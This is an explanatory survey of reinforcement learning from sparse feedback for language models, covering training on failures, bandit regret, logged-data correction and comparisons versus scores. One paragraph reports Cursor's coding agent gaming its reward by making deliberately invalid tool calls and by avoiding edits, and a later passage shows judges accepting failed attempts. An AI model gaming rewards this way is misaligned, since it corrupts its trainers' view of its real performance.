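In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model only on its correct outputs and another only on its incorrect ones, using 7,500 problems and eight outputs per problem. They then measured **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high pass@256 means the model can still usually reach a correct answer at least once in 256 attempts.

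To estimate pass@k, they sampled 256 outputs per problem and counted the correct ones. The estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of k of these outputs that contain at least one correct output, averaged over the problems. This is much less noisy than drawing k outputs once and checking whether any is correct.

| Problems solved, in % | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
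|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Failures, plus successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a reward for a correct answer gained almost as much accuracy on MATH as one trained with GRPO, and it kept the full range of its starting abilities. The model trained on successes became more accurate on the first try but lost 5.7 points at 256 tries. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

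The results differ even though the two objectives, as Zhu and colleagues write them, are the same apart from a constant. One maximizes the total probability of correct outputs, the other minimizes the total probability of incorrect ones, and these totals add up to 1. The difference in results must come from the ways training departs from the exact gradient: a limited number of samples, several steps per batch, clipping and the details of averaging. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

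Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by how training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Training on a success raises the probability of the tokens the policy wrote and lowers that of all alternatives, including those that could have led to another correct solution. Training on a failure lowers the probability of the tokens the policy wrote and raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Training on failures therefore depends on the policy already giving high probability to some good alternatives. It also stops once the policy no longer makes mistakes on a problem, because there are no failures left to train on.

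This dependence limits how far the result extends. The experiments used only Qwen models, which already have strong mathematical abilities. Training a second model, Qwen3-4B, on failures raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with its built-in reasoning mode switched on, so the model already had the ability. Training on failures alone also made performance decline after hundreds of steps, but mixing in successes at one-tenth weight prevented this.

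### Successes weighted by the failures around them

Training only on the better outputs can also work. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes WAPO, which computes advantages as GRPO does but updates only on outputs with a positive advantage. If rewards are pass/fail and advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each success is weighted by the fraction of its group that failed. In a group of eight, a single success has weight 7/8, while seven successes have weight 1/8 each.

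WAPO does not train on the failures, but it still uses the number of them. YSS and colleagues show that its average step is approximately (1 − p) times the gradient of the success rate p, so updates shrink as a prompt becomes easy. Dividing by the number of successes instead would give a factor of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1 and keeps growing on harder prompts. They prefer the first version because a rare success may be a fluke.

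They compared WAPO with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On two sets of questions that require several searches, WAPO had the best score in five of six combinations of model and dataset. In one of the largest gains, Google's Gemma model reached 34.9% on one set with WAPO and at most 24.4% with any other method. DAPO collapsed in four of the six cases, producing repetitive or irrelevant text. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, WAPO trailed the best alternative in all six combinations, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

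The search tasks differ from the mathematics tasks in reward as well as difficulty. Search outputs were graded by how much they overlapped with the correct answer, so WAPO could favour partly correct outputs that scored above their group's average. The search process was also longer and less stable, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this from the effect of graded rewards.

WAPO did not show the loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues found. On both search datasets it had the best pass@k for all three models. When YSS and colleagues tested the Qwen model trained on mathematics on the AIME 2025 problems, it solved 76.7% within 32 tries with WAPO and 70.0% with GRPO, although GRPO was well ahead on the first try. WAPO's fading weights are a likely reason that variety held up, because WAPO makes no update when all eight outputs for a problem pass, while the successes-only training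 of Zhu and colleagues still makes a full update towards those eight.

Rewarding successes does not always narrow the choice of tokens, either. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a successful output contains the third. The update raises that token's adjustable score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The 0.7 token's score falls by far the most, so, to a first approximation, the 0.2 token also becomes more likely and entropy rises. If the successful output contains the 0.7 token instead, entropy falls. Successful outputs contain both likely and unlikely tokens. YSS and colleagues found that rewarding only the likely ones gave stable training that soon stopped improving, whereas rewarding only the unlikely ones led to collapse.

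In one direct comparison on mathematics problems, using the small model SmolLM3-3B, WAPO outperformed both RAFT++ and the successes-only method of Zhu and colleagues. RAFT++ drifted towards very short answers. It divides each output's update by the output's number of tokens, so short and long successes have equal total weight, and each token in a short success counts for more.

### Credit for beating the runner-up

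All the methods so far treat the average quality of single outputs as the goal. If the user will sample K outputs and keep only the best, the goal is instead the expected highest score in a group. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, build on a policy gradient for this goal, in which the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (highest score in the group) − (highest score among the other outputs).

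The subtracted term does not depend on output i, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged, like any valid baseline. For every output except the winner, the two terms are equal and the advantage is zero. The winner's advantage is its lead over the runner-up.

With scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2, the highest score without output A would be B's 8, so A gets an advantage of 1. B, C and D get nothing. (Other schemes reward an output for each rival it beats.) With scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, A gets 8. Picking the best output would give the same result in both cases, so this method needs graded scores even though it trains on only one output.

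With pass/fail rewards, the winner scores higher than the runner-up only if it is the only output that passes. In a group of five with a pass rate of one half, that happens 16% of the time, and the other groups contribute nothing to training. Mahajan and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean reward from the winner's, instead of the runner-up's reward, and choose at random among tied winners. Any group with mixed results then produces an update, so 94% of groups in this example are useful.

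The change alters the goal. When a single policy writes all K outputs, the average step becomes the gradient of

pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@K/K.

Pass@1 is missing from the sum, so nothing in the objective directly rewards getting the answer right on the first try.

Mahajan and colleagues take the idea further by training five policies together. The policies share one language model, but each has its own small add-on, and each writes one of the five outputs. Only the winning policy receives an update, so a policy gains most by solving problems the others miss. The comparison was a single policy that wrote all five outputs and learned from the same advantages. Averages over three runs were:

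| Problems solved, in % | One policy, 1 try | Five policies, 1 try | One policy, 5 tries | Five policies, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Mathematical word problems | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

Together, the five specialists solved more problems than the single policy on every task, but on three of the four tasks the average specialist did worse than the single policy. Size does not explain the gain on Sudoku, where the single policy still scored 74.2% with an add-on five times as large. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the number of policies. With the lead over the runner-up as the advantage, the five policies solved 75.9% of the Sudoku problems, 4.4 points fewer than with the group mean. The lead over the runner-up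 gives the exact gradient for the best-of-five goal, while the group mean gives a biased gradient but produced updates more often.

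## When only the chosen output is ever scored

Once a model is in public use, its developers mostly get bandit feedback, because each user usually sees and rates only one output. Meta's chatbot, for example, lets users attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned these reactions into training data by labelling an answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a label carries at most 0.011 bits on average.

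### The cost of seeing one score per round

Online learning theory covers a simplified version of this problem. A learner has K fixed options and T rounds. In each round it chooses an option and earns that option's score, between 0 and 1. Its **regret** is the total the best single option would have earned, minus the learner's own total. In a language-model system, the options might be K ready-made prompts, as in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), where the log has a reward only for the text the chosen prompt produced.

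With **full feedback**, the learner sees every option's score after each round, like an investor who buys one stock but can look up the others. With bandit feedback, it sees only the score of its own choice. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee in each case, ignoring constant factors:

- full feedback: √(T ln K)
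- bandit feedback: √(TK)

Some regret is unavoidable even with full feedback. Suppose every score is a coin flip. No strategy can then expect a total above T/2, but one of the K options will finish ahead by luck. Each option's total varies by order √T, and the highest of the K totals exceeds T/2 by order √(T ln K).

With bandit feedback, the learner must divide its T observations among the K options. Each option gets about T/K scores, so the error in its average is of order √(K/T). An option that is better by this amount is hard to tell from the rest, and a learner that fails to choose it for T rounds loses about T × √(K/T) = √(TK) in total score.

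The ratio of the two is √(K/ln K), which is 1.7 for 4 options and 12 for 1,000. To reach the same average regret per round, the learner with bandit feedback needs 2.9 times as many rounds with 4 options and 145 times as many with 1,000. But full feedback requires K scores in every round. Bandit feedback therefore needs fewer scores in total, 145 for every 1,000 that full feedback needs when there are 1,000 options, but users receive poor choices for many more rounds.

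### Squared regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, connect regret to information. Thompson sampling is a strategy that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The **information ratio** measures how much regret the learner pays for what it finds out:

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about which option is best).

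If Γ never exceeds some limit, neither does the total regret. The regret in a round is √(Γ × information gained). For a given total of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when the information arrives evenly over the rounds. The total can't exceed H, the learner's initial uncertainty about which option is best. Therefore

total regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T).

The form of the feedback affects Γ. Let α be the probability that an option is best, which is also how often Thompson sampling chooses it. Let g be how much the learner's expected score for that option would rise if the learner found out it was best. The expected regret in a round is the sum of α × g over the options. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of g in the expected score requires a KL divergence of at least 2g² nats.

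With full feedback, the learner sees the evidence about the best option no matter which option it chose. The information gained is at least the sum of 2αg². The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so that sum is at least twice the squared regret, and Γ ≤ 1/2.

With bandit feedback, the learner gets that evidence only if it also chose the option, which happens with probability α. This extra factor of α lowers the guaranteed information to the sum of 2α²g², a quarter of the previous amount when there are four equally likely options. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared regret is at most K times the sum of α²g², so **Γ ≤ K/2**.

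The limit on total regret therefore rises from √(HT/2) to √(KHT/2). For 4 equally likely options, H is 1.39 nats, so over 1,000 rounds the limit is 26 points with full feedback and 53 with bandit feedback. Prior knowledge lowers both limits. If the learner starts out 97% sure of one option and gives the other three 1% each, the bandit limit falls to 18 points.

These limits differ by a factor of √K, or 32 for 1,000 options, but the best achievable rates differ by only a factor of 12. The bandit limit is too loose by a factor that grows as √(ln K). *A Bit Better?* (2021) removes this factor by measuring information gain differently. Bits of entropy are therefore a useful but inexact guide to the effect of missing scores.

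### Feedback only after acceptance

Some systems can also show nothing. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. If Tab withholds a suggestion, there is no record of whether the programmer would have accepted it. Theorists call this **apple tasting**, after an inspector who learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In the version that *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines, the learner gets feedback only when it predicts 1, which here means "accept".

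If the learner overestimates how often a kind of suggestion will be accepted, it keeps showing it and the rejections correct the estimate, but if it underestimates, it may stop showing the suggestion and get no further evidence. Suppose programmers would accept one kind of suggestion 40% of the time, and the learner drops any kind whose first five examples are all rejected. It will drop this one with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and never correct the mistake. A good learner must therefore sometimes show suggestions that it predicts will be rejected.

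With such exploration, regret still grows only as √T, so *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places the problem in the "easy" class. Accepting a good item is the right decision anyway, so learning that it is good adds no regret. Learning is slower if every observation adds regret. Suppose users never rate anything, and the developer can learn only by paying experts for N audits, each of which adds one point of regret. The audits leave an error of about 1/√N in every round, so total regret is about N + T/√N. This is lowest, apart from constants, when N is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, regret is then on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for apple tasting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that can also choose which item to consider next.

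*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of Tab's reward that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing when p is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. The gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate can't show how many useful suggestions the model held back.

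A model can also learn to exploit gaps in the feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two cases from Cursor's coding agent. The team originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The agent therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team had to change the reward to stop the rate of editing from collapsing.

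### How a log can favour the worse option

Even a large log with accurate scores can be misleading. Suppose a system writes either brief or thorough answers to 1,000 prompts, half simple and half hard. Brief answers satisfy 80% of users on simple prompts and 20% on hard ones. Thorough answers do better on both, satisfying 90% and 40%. But the system writes brief answers to 90% of the simple prompts and only 10% of the hard ones.

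| Satisfied users | Simple prompts | Hard prompts | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 360 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 370 of 500 (74%) |
| Thorough answers | 45 of 50 | 180 of 450 | 225 of 500 (45%) |

Brief answers look far better in the log because the system mostly used them where any answer would have done well. Collecting more records in the same way would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

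**Inverse-probability weighting** corrects this by dividing each score by the system's probability of choosing that option for that prompt. The 360 users satisfied with brief answers to simple prompts count as 360/0.9 = 400, and the 10 satisfied with brief answers to hard prompts count as 10/0.1 = 100. The total is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, which is the true rate for brief answers across all prompts. For thorough answers, the same calculation gives 45/0.1 + 180/0.9 = 650, or 65%, which is also correct.

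The method works because an option selected with probability P gets a weight of 1/P, and the two cancel on average. But the estimate for a single prompt is either score/P, if the option was selected, or zero. For a score of 1, the variance of that estimate is 1/P − 1, which is 9 at P = 0.1 and 99 at P = 0.01. In the example, if the prompts are a random sample, the estimate for thorough answers has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The standard error would have been 1.5 points if someone had scored a thorough answer to every prompt. Equal precision from the weighted log would take about 19 times as many prompts.

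The probability of selecting each output must also be known and above zero. If the system always answers simple prompts briefly, no weighting can show how thorough answers would have scored. The algorithm of Alon and colleagues therefore makes some choices at random to keep the selection probabilities from becoming too small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that production systems record the probability of each logged action and correct for it during learning. Trainers often cap the largest corrections, as they do with importance weights.

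The policy gradient already contains this correction, because ∇ log π = ∇π/π divides each output's contribution by the probability of sampling it. Outputs from an older policy still need importance weighting, which Cursor avoids by collecting new data after each update. According to Jackson and colleagues, deploying a new version of Tab and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most developers can't update a public model that often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, trains on a fixed collection of user conversations, though it predicts major gains from a continuous loop.

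### What one score reveals about other outputs

The √(TK) rate applies when a score for one option gives no information about the others. Learning would be hopeless for a language model under that condition, because it can write so many outputs. But its outputs share facts, methods and style, and the same parameters produce them all, so a score for one also gives information about others. A user who dislikes one long-winded answer, for example, will probably dislike similar ones.

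Russo and Van Roy show that if each option has d known features, and its expected score is a weighted sum of them, then Γ is at most d/2 however many options there are. With 1,000 options and 10 features, the limit on regret is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated options. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that learning the weights approximately, which takes far less information than learning them exactly, is enough for low regret.

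The structure helps only where options share it. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, the options are K different language models, each with its own weights on the prompt's features. A score for one model helps predict how that model will do on similar prompts, but not how the other models will do. The regret limit is therefore still √K times higher when the learner sees only the chosen model's reward.

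A learner can use shared structure by training a predictor of the score and applying it to outputs that nobody rated. Such a predictor may not need inverse-probability weights. In the example of brief and thorough answers, the success rates within each type of prompt were correct, and only the pooled figures were misleading. A predictor that takes the type of prompt into account gets all four rates right, but its estimates will be biased if its inputs leave out something that influenced the system's choice.

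*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* tested this kind of feedback on a small Qwen model that assigns bank customers' queries to categories. The log held 5,000 choices and showed only whether each was right. The trained model was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the correct category for every query, and inverse-probability weights did not improve it. Training only on the choices marked right lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points and made the model overconfident. When that model was at least 95% confident, it was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the model that also learned from the wrong choices. The loss from missing scores was small partly because the simulated feedback contained no errors and the logging system gave every category some chance of selection.

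Han and colleagues trained a predictor of hearts on a million logged answers, then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. These versions had not been trained to earn hearts, so the predictor had learned something that carried over to other models' outputs.

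The predictor also makes it possible again to choose among several outputs for the same prompt. Han and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt, scored them with the predictor and trained on the best, while separate reward models covered helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes using predictors in a similar way to choose training examples. It explored many user signals but ended up using only two: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up.

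Most users leave no explicit rating, so some developers infer one from what the user writes next. *WildReward* (2026) grades these follow-up messages, with a neutral category for replies such as "Okay, next question." Polite users make ratings harder to infer. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated users and fine-tuned small models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, the final result tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

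In another of Kongsilp's experiments, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

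## Comparisons against numerical scores

A comparison of two outputs carries at most one bit of information, while a score on a 100-point scale can carry up to 6.6 bits, though much of that may be noise. To decide how many judgements to buy, a trainer needs to know how precisely each one measures the difference in quality between outputs. Calculating this requires a model of how quality affects an evaluator's choices.

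### The precision of one comparison

The usual model is the **Bradley–Terry model**. If output A is better than output B by a gap of d, the evaluator prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

In this section, p is the chance that one output wins, not a pass rate. Two equally good outputs each win half the time. An output that leads by one unit wins 73% of comparisons, one that leads by two units wins 88%, and one that leads by 2.94 units wins 95%. These units are logistic, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 95% chance is odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 = 2.94. Reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons usually rely on this formula. Training adjusts their scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

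**Fisher information** measures how much precision one judgement adds to an estimate of the gap. Precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate, and the precisions of independent judgements add up. To find the Fisher information, take the slope of the result's log-probability as the gap changes, square it, and average over the possible results. The slope is 1 − p if A wins and −p if A loses, so

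Fisher information = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The Fisher information from one comparison is 0.25 when outputs A and B are evenly matched and about 0.05 when A wins 95% of the time. With evenly matched outputs, 100 comparisons therefore measure the gap with a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 units. When A wins 95% of the time, the same precision takes 526 comparisons, because A wins nearly every one, as it also would if the gap were much larger.

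### When scores are more precise

Suppose the evaluator instead scores each output on the logistic scale, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between two scores has a variance of 2σ², so its precision is 1/(2σ²). For evenly matched outputs, this exceeds the 0.25 that a comparison provides if σ is below √2, or about 1.4. When one output would win 95% of comparisons, scoring is more informative if σ is below about 3.2, because scores measure wide gaps as precisely as narrow ones, while comparisons become less informative as the gap widens.

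This calculation weighs two scores against one comparison. If one score takes as much effort as one comparison, the break-even noise for a single pair falls to 1. For a large set of outputs, it rises back towards 1.4. Scores also measure the overall level of quality, which comparisons do not, and measuring that level takes only a small share of the effort in a large set.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the evaluator forms an impression of each output, with random error from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the output that made the better impression. The error has a standard deviation of 1.28, which is just under the break-even point. Scores would therefore be slightly more informative than comparisons if the evaluator could write these impressions down without further error. If writing them down adds noise with a standard deviation above 0.6, comparisons are more informative.

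With normally distributed errors, known as the **Thurstone model**, it is easy to calculate what a comparison loses. Suppose the evaluator has two noisy scores in mind and reports only which is higher. For any yes-or-no result, the Fisher information is the squared slope of its probability divided by p(1 − p). For equal outputs, the slope is 1/(2σ√π), and p(1 − p) is ¼, so

Fisher information = (1 / (4πσ²)) / ¼ = 1/(πσ²).

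The two scores would have given 1/(2σ²). The comparison keeps 2/π of that, or 64%, even though it reduces two scores of any precision to a single bit. About 157 comparisons therefore carry as much information as 100 pairs of scores. The share falls as the gap widens, to 22% when one output wins 95% of the time.

### Inconsistent scales

Comparing outputs directly avoids the error that differences in evaluators' strictness can add to scores. Suppose scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and evaluators' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. If one evaluator scores both outputs, the strictness cancels, and the precision is 0.5, twice the 0.25 of a comparison. If different evaluators score them, the variance is 2 × (1² + 1.5²) = 6.5, and the precision drops to 0.15, below that of a comparison.

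The Mechanical Turk experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, the source of the earlier speed figures, also measured errors. Shah and colleagues randomly assigned the 100 workers on each task to give either comparisons or numerical answers. They converted the numerical answers to comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the seven tasks had known answers. For the other two, taglines and image relevance, the error figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

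| Errors or disagreements, in % | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising taglines | 29 | 31 |
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40 | 46 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22 | 27 |

Direct comparisons did better in all seven tasks, but this test only measured order, which is what comparisons are designed to capture. A fairer test is whether comparisons also produce better numerical estimates. Shah and colleagues tested this on the three tasks with suitable data. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted the Thurstone model to the comparisons and a model with normal noise to the numbers, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring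 the error.

| Average over 100 draws | Spelling | Distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, from comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, from numbers | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Rank correlation with truth, from comparisons | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Rank correlation with truth, from numbers | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

For distances, comparisons halved the squared error. For spelling mistakes, where direct comparisons had been wrong almost as often as those derived from scores, the two formats did equally well. The difference for piano notes was small compared with the variation between draws, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Shah and colleagues therefore advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and choosing between them based on the noise.

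Their proof that both kinds of error shrink at the same rate supports this advice only in general terms. Its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, which is too wide a gap to locate the break-even point. For outputs of similar quality, the Fisher information gives that point.

The choice of pairs also affects precision. Suppose an evaluator makes 240 comparisons among 16 outputs of nearly equal quality. If the comparisons cover all 120 pairs, the estimated gap between any two outputs has a standard error of 0.5 units. If the evaluator compares every output with a single reference output, the gap between any two of the others has a standard error of 0.7. If the evaluator arranges the outputs in a line and compares only neighbours, the errors accumulate, and the gap between the two ends has a standard error of 1.9. *Estimation from Pairwise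 Comparisons*, by Shah and colleagues, proves that comparing all pairs or using a common reference gives the best possible rate for the total error, whereas a line gives a worse one.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge responses by scoring them or by comparing them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the scoring judge reads one response and gives a single whole-number score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness combined, without an explanation. The comparing judge reads two responses and answers A, B or a tie, along with a confidence rating. This rating can restore some of the information about how much better one response is, which a choice alone leaves out.

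*SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which comparing responses was typically more reliable than scoring them one at a time. But it rejects pairwise judging for evaluating many models, its own purpose, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and 64 make 2,016.

Comparisons can also be easier to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave outputs features that the judging model favored but that did not improve them. The judge's pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, and its absolute scores in only 9%. This is likely because a judge forced to choose between two similar outputs has few other differences to base its choice on.

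Fisher information accounts only for random noise, so it does not capture this kind of error. If a judge consistently favours an irrelevant feature, more comparisons don't correct the bias, and a policy in training can learn to produce the feature. Comparisons therefore work well when a judge's scale drifts, but they are risky when the judge has a bias that the policy can exploit.

### Picking from larger groups

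The **Plackett–Luce model** extends Bradley–Terry to any number of outputs. Each output has a weight, equal to e raised to the power of its quality, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, A wins half the time and B a quarter. To rank the outputs, the evaluator repeatedly picks a winner from those that remain. The order A, B, C, D then has a probability of 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

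The model assumes that the odds of A beating B don't depend on what else is in the group. Near-duplicates break this assumption, and outputs that one policy writes for the same prompt are often near-duplicates. If the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A, B wins a third of the time when the group contains only A and B. With an exact copy of A in the group, the model predicts that B will win a fifth of the time, but an evaluator who treats the copies as one option would still pick B a third of the time.

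Suppose all K outputs in a group are about equally good. Each then wins with probability 1/K, so picking the best one gives Fisher information of (1/K)(1 − 1/K) about each output's quality, which sums to 1 − 1/K over the group. This total is ½ for a pair and always below 1, so a pick from a group of any size gives less than twice the information of a pick from a pair. A ranking is a series of picks, first from all K outputs, then from the remaining K − 1, and so on down to 2, and the information from these picks adds up.

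| Relative to one comparison of a pair | 4 outputs | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best: limit in bits | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pick the best: precision | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Full ranking: limit in bits | 4.6 | 44 | 296 |
| Full ranking: precision | 3.8 | 25 | 119 |

Picking the best of 64 outputs is worth six pairwise comparisons in bits, but it provides only as much precision as two. If the evaluator instead split the 64 outputs into 32 pairs and picked a winner in each, they would get the precision of all 32 comparisons.

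A theorem by Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, reaches a similar conclusion for a learner searching for a good option. There are n options, and in each round the learner chooses k of them and sees which one wins. It must find an option that would beat the best one with a probability above ½ − ε, and it may fail with a probability of at most δ. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs is at least of the order

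(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ).

The limit does not depend on the group size, k. With 100 options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 30,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, whether the learner sees pairs or groups of 50. A larger group tests more options at once, but each good option wins less often. If the evaluator ranks the best m options in each round, the limit falls by a factor of m, so ranking the top five could reduce 30,000 rounds to 6,000. Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of both limits.

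The theorem assumes that choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, that every group has exactly k options and that ε is at most 0.35. It also describes the worst case, in which one option is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. When one option is far better, large groups do help. Suppose the best of 64 options would beat each of the others 95% of the time. In 20 picks from the whole group, it would be picked about 4.6 times on average, and each other option about 0.24 times. Twenty pairwise comparisons could include at most 40 of the 64 options.

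These results concern separate options, but a reward model must generalize to outputs that nobody has judged. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed how well a reward model learns from rankings of K outputs. To train its early model InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. The pairs are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A must rank above C. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs but gives the precision of only 3.8 independent comparisons.

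Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting the ranking still leads to the right rewards as the data grows, but that fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking is more precise once there is enough data. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine outputs per ranking than with four. The proofs assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that K is small. Their upper bound on the whole-ranking method's error increases with K. They think the bound is loose, but because it increases with K, the theorem doesn't show how much a longer ranking helps.

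Precise estimates can still produce a bad policy if some outputs rarely appear in the comparisons, because a policy that seeks the highest estimated reward may choose one of those outputs when its estimate is high by luck. In an example with four options, Zhu and colleagues show that such a policy loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however much data the trainer collects. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate solves the problem. They argue that the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model has a similar effect.

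### Trade-offs between prompts

Even perfect comparisons leave out how much better one answer is than another, which a trainer needs to know. Suppose an update improves the answers to 90 prompts by 0.1 points each and worsens the answers to 10 others by 2 points each. An evaluator who compares the old and new answers prompt by prompt prefers the new ones 90% of the time, although total quality has fallen by 11 points.

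Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can reliably choose the model a developer prefers if it sees only which answer is better for each prompt. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They prefer different models, yet their comparisons are identical. An algorithm that sees only the comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

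The proof assumes that labels are noise-free and that every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If the developers compared improvements across prompts, for example by choosing between a corrected medical answer and a better-worded poem, their choices would differ and reveal the trade-off. Zhu and colleagues note that their own results extend to comparisons across prompts.

Noise also provides a way around the theorem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap produces more lopsided choices, so the frequency of wins reveals the size of the gap. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency measures agreement, not importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would assign the two improvements the same size. They also point out that most datasets compare any given pair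 only once, which can't reveal a frequency.

*ResponseRank* (2025) partly answers the second objection. A neural network is a smooth function, so it can pool evidence from similar pairs and estimate frequencies even if each exact pair appears only once. *ResponseRank* also concedes that the standard training objective may not recover the true probabilities from one-off choices. Pooling doesn't answer the spelling objection, and very lopsided choices measure gaps poorly even with pooling. At a win rate of 99%, a comparison has only a twenty-fifth of the precision it has at even odds.

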